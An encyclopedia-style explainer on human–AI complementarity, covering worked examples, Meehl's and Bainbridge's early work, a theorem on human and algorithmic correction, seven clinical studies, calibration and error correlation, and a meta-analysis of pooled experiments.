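# Human–AI complementarity: when people and AI systems make better decisions together

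## What it means for people and AI to decide better together

Human–AI complementarity means that a person and an AI system together make more accurate decisions than either makes alone. It is relevant wherever someone decides with a model's advice or checks a model's decisions. Examples include a radiologist using software that marks suspicious spots, a judge consulting a risk score, and a manager ordering stock with a model's advice. Researchers in medicine, psychology, economics and computer science study complementarity, and some call it "synergy". In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) consider it the reason to form such a team, since otherwise one could rely on the people or the AI alone.

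A full test measures the accuracy of the person alone, the AI alone, and the person with the AI. Augmentation means that the person is more accurate with the AI than without it. Complementarity means that the person with the AI is more accurate than either one alone. A team can easily achieve augmentation without complementarity.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a doctor and an AI system read the same 100 scans and answer yes or no to whether each shows a tumour. Alone, the doctor gets 75 right and the AI gets 85. They disagree on 30 scans, of which the AI gets 20 right and the doctor 10. The doctor then sees the AI's answers and makes the final decisions. She keeps every answer they share, so her final score depends only on how she decides the 30 scans they disagree on.

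| Answers before advice | Scans | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 65 | 65 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 9 |
| Only the doctor right | 10 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

The doctor's score rose from 75 to 80, which is augmentation. But the AI alone would have scored 85, so the hospital loses five correct readings by letting her decide. To reach complementarity, she would have to get at least 21 of the 30 disagreements right, and copying the AI every time would get only 20. If she had taken the AI's answer in 16 of the 20 cases where it was right, and kept her own in 8 of the 10 where it was wrong, the team would have scored 89.

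On four scans she gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. This is over-reliance, also known as automation bias. On eleven she held on to a wrong answer against correct advice, which is under-reliance. The two pull against each other: a warning that the AI makes mistakes might rescue some of the four scans and add to the eleven. (Usage varies here. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, list all eight combinations of a right or wrong person, AI and final decision, and their label for switching to a correct AI answer is "beneficial over-reliance". Below, over-reliance always means following the AI when it is wrong.)

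Experiments have produced both outcomes. Cabrera and colleagues ran the same experiment on several tasks, keeping the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compares two of the results. People alone scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, and people with the AI scored 69%. People alone scored 81% at classifying pictures of birds, the AI scored 73%, and people with the AI scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves, but two tasks cannot settle this. The hotel review result is more typical. In the experiments they pooled, people with AI did better on average than people alone, but not better than whichever of the person or the AI did best alone.

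The meaning of a reported improvement depends on the comparison behind it. Many studies show that people with AI outperform people without it, but don't test whether the AI alone would have done better still. Studies also differ in what they count as a "person alone". In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, a 2026 experiment on ordering stock, people working with a language model scored about 10% higher than the better of the human-only and model-only arrangements. That is complementarity, but both the "human-only" participants and the language model already had the output of a conventional optimisation algorithm.

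### Ground truth and calibration

Counting right answers requires ground truth, the answer treated as correct. For a scan, it might come from a later biopsy or a panel of experts, and either can be wrong. It also tends to arrive late. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that complementarity can therefore be judged only on past cases. A doctor cannot use it to decide whether to follow the AI on the scan in front of her, and if she had the ground truth she would not need the AI. They add that the measure is relative. A team that names the right disease in 30 cases out of 100 achieves complementarity if the doctor and the AI each manage 25 alone, even though the team is wrong in the other 70.

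When she decides, the doctor knows how confident she is and often how confident the AI is. Stated confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right, so that about 70% of answers given 70% confidence are correct. If both parties are calibrated on a yes-or-no question, siding with the more confident one is a sensible rule, because a 90% answer is more likely to be right than a 60% one. But if the AI gives 90% confidence to answers that are right only two times in three, the same rule can lead her to accept the AI's answer when her own is more likely to be right. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, a study that includes people paired with language models that outperform them, treats calibration as a requirement for complementarity.

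Calibration is not the same as accuracy. If 10% of patients have a tumour, a system that gives every patient a 10% chance of having one is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help distinguish patients who have a tumour from those who don't.

### Ways of arranging the work

In the most studied arrangement, assistance, the AI gives advice and a person makes the decision. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, distinguish four timings:

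- Concurrent advice appears together with the problem.
- Sequential advice appears only after the person has given an answer, which the person may then revise.
- On-demand advice appears when the person asks for it.
- Delayed advice appears after a wait, which leaves time to think.

Holding advice back may help because an early suggestion can anchor the person, who then searches for reasons to agree with it. Some of the studies that Steyvers and Kumar review found that people made better decisions when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, but others found no difference in overall performance. Sequential advice does help researchers, because it leaves a record of what the person thought beforehand. Without that record, they can't tell which of the doctor's errors came from over-reliance.

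In selective automation, the AI decides some cases alone, usually those where it is confident, and people decide the rest. Steyvers and Kumar describe a version in which people help write the rule that sorts the cases, so they keep control over which kinds of decision they hand to the AI. Dividing the cases may be the better approach. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews work by Agarwal and colleagues, including a large experiment with radiologists, and concludes that the main gains come from sending each case to either the person or the AI, whichever suits it better, and not from having both decide together.

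Full automation removes the person from individual decisions. It is also the benchmark a team has to beat when the person is weaker than the AI, and in principle this should be easy. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows, within its model, that a person who combined the AI's information with their own perfectly would always add something. But real people may count the same facts twice, by treating the AI's opinion as independent confirmation when it rests largely on facts they have already considered. When the model includes this error, the AI does better alone once its capability passes a certain level.

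In human review, the AI decides first, and a person checks the decision and may overturn it. Some laws require such a check. The person can make the final decision, as they can when an AI assists them, but under review the AI's decision stands unless someone acts. A reviewer who is tired, rushed or unsure will therefore tend to leave the AI's errors in place.

### Meehl's formulas and Bainbridge's operators

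Researchers were comparing people with formulas long before modern AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistics. Meehl had between 16 and 20 usable studies, nearly all about success in schooling or training, reoffending, or recovery from psychosis. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as good as the clinician's or better. Meehl thought the evidence too thin for a sweeping generalisation, but later studies had similar results. In a later preface, excerpted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he cites a review of 136 studies in which the clinician's informal method did better in no more than 5%.

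One of the studies in the book comes close to a modern experiment on AI advice. Melton asked fourteen counsellors to predict the first-year grades of 543 college students. Each counsellor interviewed the student for at least 45 minutes and had several test results. A formula predicted the same grades from two numbers, an aptitude score and the student's high school rank. Eleven counsellors were less accurate than the formula, and the other three were more accurate by margins too small to be significant.

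Melton also looked at counsellors who knew the formula's prediction. They still tended to do worse than the formula, though this result was of borderline significance. But with the formula's table, the weak predictors among them did as well as the good ones. These results show augmentation without complementarity.

Meehl also described when a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, but the clinician knows that he has just broken his leg. The clinician should ignore the formula. A person can complement a more accurate AI only if there are cases like this, where the person is right and the AI is wrong, and Campagner and colleagues explicitly assume in their mathematics that such cases exist. But knowing a decisive fact, like the broken leg, can feel much the same as having a hunch. Melton's counsellors presumably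 thought their interviews had told them something the formula had missed, but mostly the interviews hadn't.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) considered chemical plants, power stations and aircraft, where engineers had automated most of the work and kept an operator for emergencies. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Taking away the easy parts of a job can also make the hard parts harder. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may be a beginner again when it fails, which is when the job requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience.

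The paper also identifies problems with having people monitor automation. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even a motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Bainbridge also called monitoring "an impossible task" when a computer has taken over because it makes better decisions than the operator, since the operator then has no good basis for judging which of its decisions to accept.

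The paper draws on engineering cases and contains few measurements, so it can't be used to estimate how much skill a doctor or a caseworker would lose. But it applies directly to two of the arrangements above. Under human review, a more accurate AI makes errors rarer, and people are worst at catching rare errors. Under selective automation, the person receives mostly difficult cases, so someone who is right 75% of the time across all cases may do considerably worse on those.

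### Where the gain could come from

If the person and the AI made identical decisions, combining them would achieve nothing. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, trace the useful differences to two sources. One may have information the other lacks, as when a doctor has spoken to the patient and the AI has only a medical image. Or both may have the same information but differ in their ability to use it.

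They also separate the gains a team can get by choosing between the doctor's and the AI's answers from those that take real collaboration. In the invented example, the AI makes 15 errors. The doctor was right on ten of those scans, so the team could correct them by choosing the doctor's answer. Both were wrong on the other five, and correcting those would take an answer that neither had proposed. That is hard to imagine with a yes-or-no question, but easier when there are several possible answers. For example, if the doctor suspects a malignant tumour and the AI finds no tumour, exchanging reasons might lead them to conclude that there is a benign one.

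Hemmer and colleagues tested each source in an online experiment. In the one on information, 101 participants estimated the prices of 15 houses, first alone and then with an AI's estimate in view. The AI based its estimates on the address, the size and the number of rooms. Some participants had only these facts. Others also saw a photograph of the house, which gave them information the AI lacked, as in a mild version of the broken-leg example.

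| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person with AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |

The team's lead over the AI was small and not statistically significant without the photograph, but it was significant with it, even though people working alone were still clearly worse than the AI. So the weaker partner can improve on the stronger one when it has something new to contribute. But the photograph helped the team much less than it helped people working alone, cutting the team's error by about $12,000 and people's own error by about $51,000. The ground truth is also a little odd, because it was the seller's asking price, not the sale price.

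In an experiment on ability, 144 participants classified distorted photographs of everyday things such as dogs, cars and aeroplanes. People alone were wrong about 30% of the time. Half the experiment used an ordinary image classifier, and the other half used one that the researchers had trained to do well on images people find hard. Each classifier alone was wrong on 27% of the 15 test images. People were wrong 25% of the time when working with the ordinary classifier and 15% of the time when working with the specially trained one.

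This is strong evidence that, at equal accuracy, an AI whose weaknesses differ from a person's makes a much better partner. It doesn't show that an AI can have different weaknesses without losing accuracy overall. The complementary classifier made more errors than the other over the full set of test images (34% against 27%), and the researchers had picked the 15 images so that the two would be equally accurate.

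### Reasons other than accuracy

When an AI is more accurate than the person, the person can improve by always following it. Steyvers and Kumar note that this raises the question of why, apart from ethical and legal considerations, the person should stay in the process. Those considerations are a large part of the answer people give. Gonzalez and colleagues hold that an AI system cannot bear responsibility for harm and that people have the legitimacy to choose between competing values, so people should set the goals and approve consequential decisions. Another reason is trust, since Bainbridge expected that the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human component.

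Such aims can conflict with accuracy or with one another. Ferrario and colleagues observe that a team may become more accurate overall while its errors fall more heavily on one group of people. A team may also gain accuracy but spend the time the AI was meant to save on checking its output. If law, ethics or safety ruled out full automation, the hospital in the example could not choose the AI's solo score of 85, so the relevant measure would be the doctor's improvement from 75 to 80.

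## The mathematical conditions for a team to beat its better member

The doctor in the invented example got 80 scans right with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 85. When she overruled the AI, she was right 6 times and wrong 11 times, which accounts for the difference (85 + 6 − 11 = 80). On her own she got 75 right, and switching to the AI's answer gained her 9 right answers and lost her 4 (75 + 9 − 4 = 80). Campagner and colleagues build a theorem on this arithmetic and apply it to seven clinical studies.

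### Human correction and its mirror image

For each case, three digits show whether the person, the AI and the final decision, in that order, were right (1) or wrong (0).

| Pattern | What happened |
|---|---|
| 111 | Both were right, and the answer stood |
| 110 | Both were right, but the final decision was wrong |
| 101 | The person was right and resisted wrong advice |
| 100 | The person was right but followed wrong advice (over-reliance) |
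| 011 | The person was wrong and accepted right advice |
| 010 | The person was wrong and rejected right advice (under-reliance) |
| 001 | Both were wrong, but the final decision was right |
| 000 | Both were wrong, and so was the final decision |

Human correction means that when the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the person is right more often than wrong, so pattern 101 is more common than 010. Algorithmic correction means that when the final decision sides with the AI against the person, the AI is right more often than wrong, so 011 is more common than 100.

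The team's accuracy is the share of decisions whose last digit is 1, and the AI's accuracy is the share whose middle digit is 1. Subtracting one from the other, and then doing the same for the person, gives two equations:

Team − AI = (101 − 010) + (001 − 110)

Team − person = (011 − 100) + (001 − 110)

The last bracket covers cases in which the person and the AI agreed but the final decision differed from their shared answer. If that never happens, the bracket is zero, and the team beats the AI exactly when human correction holds and beats the person exactly when algorithmic correction holds. Complementarity requires both, which is the theorem. If people sometimes abandon a shared answer, each correction has to be large enough to outweigh any accuracy they lose by doing so.

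When the AI is more accurate than the person, a team that beats the AI also beats the person, so whether the team beats both depends only on human correction. It depends only on algorithmic correction when the person is more accurate. A hospital with an AI more accurate than its doctors therefore only needs to check whether the doctors are right more than half the time when they overrule it.

A doctor can follow right advice and resist wrong advice more often than not, which researchers call appropriate reliance, and the team can still score lower than the AI alone. Suppose the doctor had accepted the AI's answer in 11 of the 20 cases where only the AI was right, and kept her own in 6 of the 10 where only she was right. Her overrulings would have been right 6 times and wrong 9 times, so the team would have scored 82, three points below the AI.

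The theorem follows from arithmetic and holds for any set of decisions, so no experiment could confirm or refute it. It is useful because it shows which of a team's errors to count.

### Seven clinical studies

In all seven studies, clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision, so every decision falls into one of the eight patterns. The percentages below are calculated from the counts that Campagner and colleagues published.

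| Study | Person | AI | Team | Sided with person: right / wrong | Sided with AI: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Spinal X-rays | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |
| Bleeding risk in the bowel | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
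| Ulcerative colitis activity | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Colorectal lesions | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |

In the knee study, 12 radiologists made 1,548 decisions. The AI was right in 1,242 of them, and the radiologists on their own were right in 1,181. The radiologists disagreed with the AI 507 times and kept their own answer in 440 of those cases, where they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. This left the team 36 correct decisions behind the AI. The radiologists also changed 11 right answers that the AI had agreed with and corrected only one case where both had been wrong, which put the team another 10 behind. The team finished with 1,196 correct decisions, more than the radiologists alone but fewer than the AI.

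In the colorectal study, 21 endoscopists judged lesions in 504 video clips. They were more accurate than the AI but still gained by switching to its answers. They switched 1,367 times, and the AI was right in 827 of those cases and wrong in 540, which added 287 correct answers to their initial score of 8,131. They gained a net 72 more by changing answers on which they and the AI had agreed, perhaps because the second look made them reconsider. Their final score was 8,490 out of 10,580.

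The endoscopists were much better than the radiologists at telling good advice from bad. They kept their own answer 64% of the time when the AI was wrong and 23% of the time when it was right. The radiologists kept theirs almost as often when the AI was right (84%) as when it was wrong (91%).

Three of the seven studies, on X-rays, ulcerative colitis and colorectal lesions, showed complementarity. In all three, the people were more accurate than the AI, though only by one point in the X-ray study. In the other four, the AI was more accurate and human correction failed. Campagner and colleagues call this the "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI can prevent complementarity by making people less willing to correct it, so its errors go uncaught.

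Their own counts don't fit that explanation well. In each of the four failures, the clinicians rejected the AI's advice more often than they accepted it when it was right, and far more often when it was wrong. In the bleeding-risk study, they rejected right advice 649 times out of 1,025 and accepted wrong advice 75 times out of 485. This is under-reliance, and arithmetic is enough to explain it. If an AI is right in most disagreements, a person who keeps their own answer out of habit will be wrong in most of the cases where they overrule it.

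The studies also provide uneven evidence. Five used a simulated AI, and the two that used a real one, on X-rays and colorectal lesions, both showed complementarity. When researchers supply the AI's answers, they also decide which cases it gets wrong, and a real system might err on different ones. Asking clinicians to commit to an answer first may have made them more reluctant to change their minds. The X-ray study, which had the largest gain, used only seven orthopaedists and 12 images, so its 288 decisions must include many repeat readings of the same images.

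### Why calibrated confidence is not enough

The earlier rule of siding with the more confident party may mislead a doctor who cannot know who is right, even when both parties are calibrated. Calibration means that, of all the answers a party gives with 90% confidence, about 90% are right, but the ones the other party disputes may be right much less often.

Suppose a doctor and an AI read 150 scans at each of two hospitals. Each gives every answer with either 90% or 60% confidence, and when they disagree, the doctor is more confident in half the cases and the AI in the other half.

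| What they say | Scans | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer, both 90% confident | 90 | 90 right | 80 right |
| Same answer, both 60% confident | 40 | 20 right | 30 right |
| Different answers, one 90% and one 60% confident | 20 | The 60% answer is always right | The 90% answer is always right |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated at both hospitals, and each scores 120 out of 150. At hospital A, for example, the doctor gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, of which 90 are right, and 50 with 60% confidence, of which 30 are right. Siding with the more confident party scores 130 at hospital B but only 110 at hospital A, which is worse than either alone. Averaging their probabilities does no better, because a 90% chance of a tumour and a 40% chance average to 65%, so the team still gives the more confident party's answer. Siding with the less confident party would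 work at hospital A but fail at hospital B.

Each combination of answers from the doctor and the AI is equally common at both hospitals, so their answers can't reveal which hospital they are in. The only safe policy is to always follow the doctor or always follow the AI, and the team is then no more accurate than the one it follows.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, study fixed rules that turn two or more parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. They prove that any such rule guaranteed never to do worse than the *least* accurate party must essentially always follow the same party. For a rule that sometimes departs from each party, they construct situations in which those departures are mistakes. Mixing these situations together makes the rule less accurate than every party.

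The one exception is when a calibrated party gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. That prediction is always right, whatever else is known, so it is safe to follow. A probability of 99% is not enough, because the one error in a hundred might fall exactly where the other party disagrees. Peng and colleagues suggest an arrangement based on this exception, in which one party makes the decisions and the other overrides only obvious errors. Meehl's clinician, who knows about the broken leg, has the overriding role.

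They also identify two ways out of the theorem. One is for the parties to make their errors independently. If errors were independent in the example, and half the scans showed tumours, then when a 90% answer conflicted with a 60% answer, the 90% answer would be right six times out of seven. Independence also makes majority votes work. If three people are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. But a doctor and an AI looking at the same scan can easily be misled by the same shadow, so nobody can simply assume that their errors are independent.

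The other solution is to use records of joint performance, which show what each party said and which one was right. With a few dozen disagreements where the correct answer was known, the staff could tell which of the two hospitals they worked in. Learning to defer, a set of methods that train a model to pass cases to people, relies on such records.

The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't show how often a sensible rule fails in practice. It also applies only when answers are scored as right or wrong. If the score is the squared error of a stated probability, the average of the two probabilities never does worse than the worse party. The theorem also covers only rules that use the probabilities alone. A doctor can also look at the scan, which may help her recognize when the AI is wrong. For that reason, Campagner and colleagues let the final decision depend on the details of the case.

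### Different strengths on different cases

Records of past decisions might show that the doctor is better on some kinds of cases and the AI on others. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, work out when this is enough for complementarity. In their main example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. On average a doctor is off by 0.75 grades and an algorithm by 0.50. Patient records come in two equally common types. When the doctor combines the two opinions, she weights her own at 25% on type 1, where she is weaker, and 75% on type 2, where she is stronger.

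| Average error, in grades | Doctor | Algorithm | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moderate differences* | | | |
| Type 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Type 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| *Large differences* | | | |
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The doctor is equally good at judging when to trust herself in both versions, and neither her average error nor the AI's changes. The team achieves complementarity only in the second version, because the doctor's and the AI's strengths differ more there.

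The team's improvement over the algorithm is the average, across the two types, of the doctor's advantage (the algorithm's error minus hers) multiplied by the weight on her opinion. With large differences, this product is −0.95 × 0.25, or about −0.24, for type 1 and 0.45 × 0.75, or about 0.34, for type 2, so the team improves on the algorithm by 0.05. With moderate differences, the average is slightly negative, so the team does slightly worse than the algorithm. When the algorithm is better overall, complementarity therefore requires the doctor to be better, on balance, where her opinion gets more weight. This is a form of human correction that weights the two answers instead of choosing between them.

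Complementarity is impossible in this model under either of two conditions. If the algorithm is at least as good as the doctor on every type of case, her advantage is never positive and the team gains nothing from her. If she gives her own opinion the same weight on every case, such as about half, the team's error is a weighted average of 0.75 and 0.50, so it can't be lower than the better member's 0.50.

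Complementarity is still possible when both parties find the same cases difficult, such as blurry images. In another of the examples, both do worse on type 1 than on type 2. The doctor's errors are 1.48 and 0.02 and the algorithm's are 0.53 and 0.47, yet the team's error is 0.45.

Donahue and colleagues prove that, in their model, a team that beats its better member must do worse than the unaided doctor on some type of case. With large differences, the average error for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46 with the team. If the team did better than the doctor on every type, the algorithm would also have to be better than her on every type, which would make complementarity impossible. The added error may be harmless if the types differ only in image quality, but less so if one type consists largely of, say, older women.

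All this assumes that on each type of case the team's error lies between those of its two members. That assumption can fail for numerical estimates, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If a person values a house $50,000 too high and an AI values it $30,000 too low, the midpoint is $10,000 too high. In *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario (2026) finds a similar difference between numerical estimates and yes-or-no questions under a stricter test, in which the team has to beat whichever member did better on each case. Averaging numerical estimates can pass that test, but on a yes-or-no question the team can't pass by choosing a probability between those given by its two members.

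### Errors in common

Error correlation is the degree to which the person and the AI make their mistakes on the same cases. It limits how much a team can gain by choosing between their answers. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 4% of cases, so a team that always chose the right answer when either member had it would be right in 96%. With a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 12% of cases and the limit falls to 88%. With a correlation of 1, they always fail together, and the limit is the 80% that each achieves alone.

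A high limit doesn't help a team that chooses badly. The counts from the knee study imply an error correlation of only 0.04, and perfect choices would have made the team right 95% of the time, but it was right only 77% of the time. The colorectal study had a higher correlation, about 0.36, and a lower limit, 87%, but its team achieved complementarity. Across all seven studies, low correlation did not reliably go with success. The two invented hospitals have the same error correlation, 0.58, yet siding with the more confident party helps at one and hurts at the other.

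*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) proposes a threshold for the correlation between the human's and the AI's errors. In the paper's model, if the correlation is at or above this threshold, no rule based on the two parties' answers and stated confidence can beat the better party. For two equally accurate parties, the threshold is roughly equal to their accuracy. This simple formula holds only when both are near chance accuracy, as stated in a footnote, but the paper's example uses parties who are right 80% of the time. At that accuracy, the full formula gives a threshold of 3.2, which is impossible to reach because a correlation can't exceed 1. The formula is therefore little help with most decisions people would give to a doctor or an AI.

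How correlated are people and AI in practice? Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers sorted the same photographs. A statistical model then combined the answers in pairs and estimated the correlation between the members' underlying judgements. It was about 0.4 for a person and a classifier, about 0.7 for two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two classifiers. (Errors that models share become a problem of their own when one model judges another.)

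So a classifier gave a person more new information than a second person did. Steyvers and colleagues make use of this in their unusual definition of complementarity, which requires the mixed pair to beat both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers. The mixed pair did so only within a fairly narrow range, where the person and the classifier were about equally accurate. Their calculations show that this range would be wider, but still limited, if the correlation fell to zero.

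Confidence ratings also helped. On the most distorted photographs, mixed pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the model used only their answers, and 74.8% when it also used both members' confidence and corrected for the categories each tended to confuse. But a computer combined the answers after learning from data on joint performance, and nobody saw anyone else's answer. The experiment therefore measures how much useful information a person and a classifier have between them, and people deciding for themselves may use much less of it. The classifiers were also standard 2010s models, so the figure of 0.4 may not apply to current systems.

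One reason judgements are correlated is that both parties rely on the same facts. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* illustrates how much this can matter using a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is only 6.5%, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%, which could justify treatment where a single flag could not.

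Now suppose the AI's flag rests entirely on the X-ray the doctor has already read, so that it always matches hers. The second flag then adds nothing and the chance is still 6.5%, but a doctor who counts the X-ray twice will believe it is 83.1%. The paper calls this mistake correlation neglect, and works out its effects according to the overlap, defined as the share of the AI's information that the person already has:

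- With low overlap, the AI helps even a person who makes the mistake.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI leaves the person worse off than no AI at all, and only a stronger one helps.
- With high overlap, the AI's help is never the best option. As the AI improves, the best arrangement goes straight from the person deciding alone to the AI deciding alone.

In this model, a better AI doesn't reduce the overlap if it draws on the same kinds of source as before, because the person still knows the same proportion of the facts it picks up. A new source of information, such as a different kind of sensor, could change that.

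### When nobody knows how good the AI is

A person who knew exactly how their own judgement, the AI's and the truth were related could benefit from any new information the AI provided, even if their errors and the AI's were positively correlated. But models change often and people use them for new tasks, so people rarely know this. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a decision-maker who knows how good their own forecasts are and can see how the AI's forecasts compare with them, but doesn't know how well the AI's forecasts track the truth. A scientist choosing experiments is in this position, because asking a model to predict a hundred results takes far less work than running the experiments to check them.

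The scientist wants a way of using the AI that is certain to improve on ignoring it, however good or bad the AI is within some plausible range. This is possible if the AI's predictions have at least some minimum relationship with the truth and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the scientist's. Negative correlation means that when the scientist guesses too high, the AI tends to guess too low. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when the AI is good enough, and the scientist poor enough, to outweigh their shared errors. Byun and Wilder see this as a step towards automation, because the case for using the AI then rests largely on the scientist's weakness. Their benchmark is the scientist alone, so they guarantee augmentation, which amounts to complementarity only when the scientist is a better forecaster than the AI.

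They then looked at real forecasts by people and by GPT-5, an OpenAI language model from 2025, in two datasets. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.216 for 43 survey experiments in the social sciences and 0.963 for ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events. The second correlation would leave almost nothing to gain from combining the forecasts. But it looks odd because the mean squared error was 0.514 for people and 0.451 for the model, whereas answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25. Errors this large may be correlated partly because of how the researchers matched or scored the forecasts.

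Byun and Wilder also tried to make the model's errors more useful by changing its instructions, for example by asking it to correct likely human errors or to argue against the obvious view. Of the 12 combinations of instruction and task, only the contrarian instruction on the survey experiments turned a positive correlation negative (−0.338). This instruction made the model's forecasts less accurate, raising their squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351. But combining these forecasts with the human ones gave an error of 0.00490, compared with 0.00510 using the model's ordinary forecasts and 0.00524 at best using the human forecasts alone.

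## How often the combination wins in pooled laboratory experiments

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments to estimate an average effect and to see what makes it larger or smaller. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) ran the first large one on whether people and AI systems do better together. They searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, found 5,126 papers and kept 74. A paper qualified only if it reported how the person alone, the AI alone and the two together performed, with enough statistics to calculate the size of the effect. The 74 papers described 106 experiments, many of which tested several conditions or used several measures of performance, so there were 370 results to pool.

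Requiring all three measurements excludes the many studies that never test the AI alone. It also excludes tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone, where a team might have its clearest advantage.

### Reading the averages

The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread), with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A positive value means the team did better than whatever it was compared with.

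In the experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), the team's g would be 1.4 against people alone and −0.4 against the AI, which was the better of the two. Every experiment in the pool allows both comparisons, and the average g is also positive against people alone and negative against the better of the two.

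| Team compared with | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| The weaker of person and AI | 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

On average, human–AI teams in the experiments did better than people alone (augmentation) but did not beat the better of the person or the AI working alone (complementarity). If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, teams would score about 6 points above people alone and about 2 points below their better member.

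The team scored higher than its better member in 140 (44%) of the 315 results for accuracy on decision tasks, though some of those leads will be due to chance.

### Who is better alone, and what the task is

Vaccaro and colleagues then looked for features of the experiments that went with better or worse results. Two stood out.

| Type of result | Number | Team against its better member (g) | 95% interval |
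|---|---|---|---|
| Person better than AI | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| AI better than person | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Creating content | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Making decisions | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

The larger difference depends on whether the person or the AI is better alone. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the pooled systems, so the result depended on when that person overruled the AI, and overruling a stronger AI is more often a mistake. On the fake reviews, for example, the team finished 4 points below the AI. Assuming people kept the answers they shared with the AI, their overrulings were wrong four more times than they were right for every 100 reviews. On the bird pictures, the team finished 17 points above the AI, so under the same assumption the overrulings were right 17 more times than they were wrong for every 100 pictures.

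People nevertheless gained more from the AI on the reviews (14 points) than on the birds (9 points). Across the pooled experiments, the average improvement over the person alone was also larger where the AI was better than the person (0.74) than where the person was better (0.40). A study that only compares people with and without AI will therefore tend to report its largest improvements where the AI alone would have done even better.

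The second difference is between decision tasks and creation tasks. A decision task requires choosing among set options or giving a number, as in spotting deepfakes, forecasting demand or diagnosing a patient. A creation task requires producing something open-ended, such as text, an image or code. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people and AI can share creative work because some parts need human insight and an AI can fill in the routine parts. But in most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between their answers.

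The evidence on creation tasks is thin. There are only 34 results, and their average could easily be zero, although it is significantly better than the average for decisions. Combining people and AI also doesn't always help with creative work. In one of the pooled experiments, an AI drafted summaries of online posts and people edited them. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's own (4.7) but worse than those people wrote by themselves (5.8).

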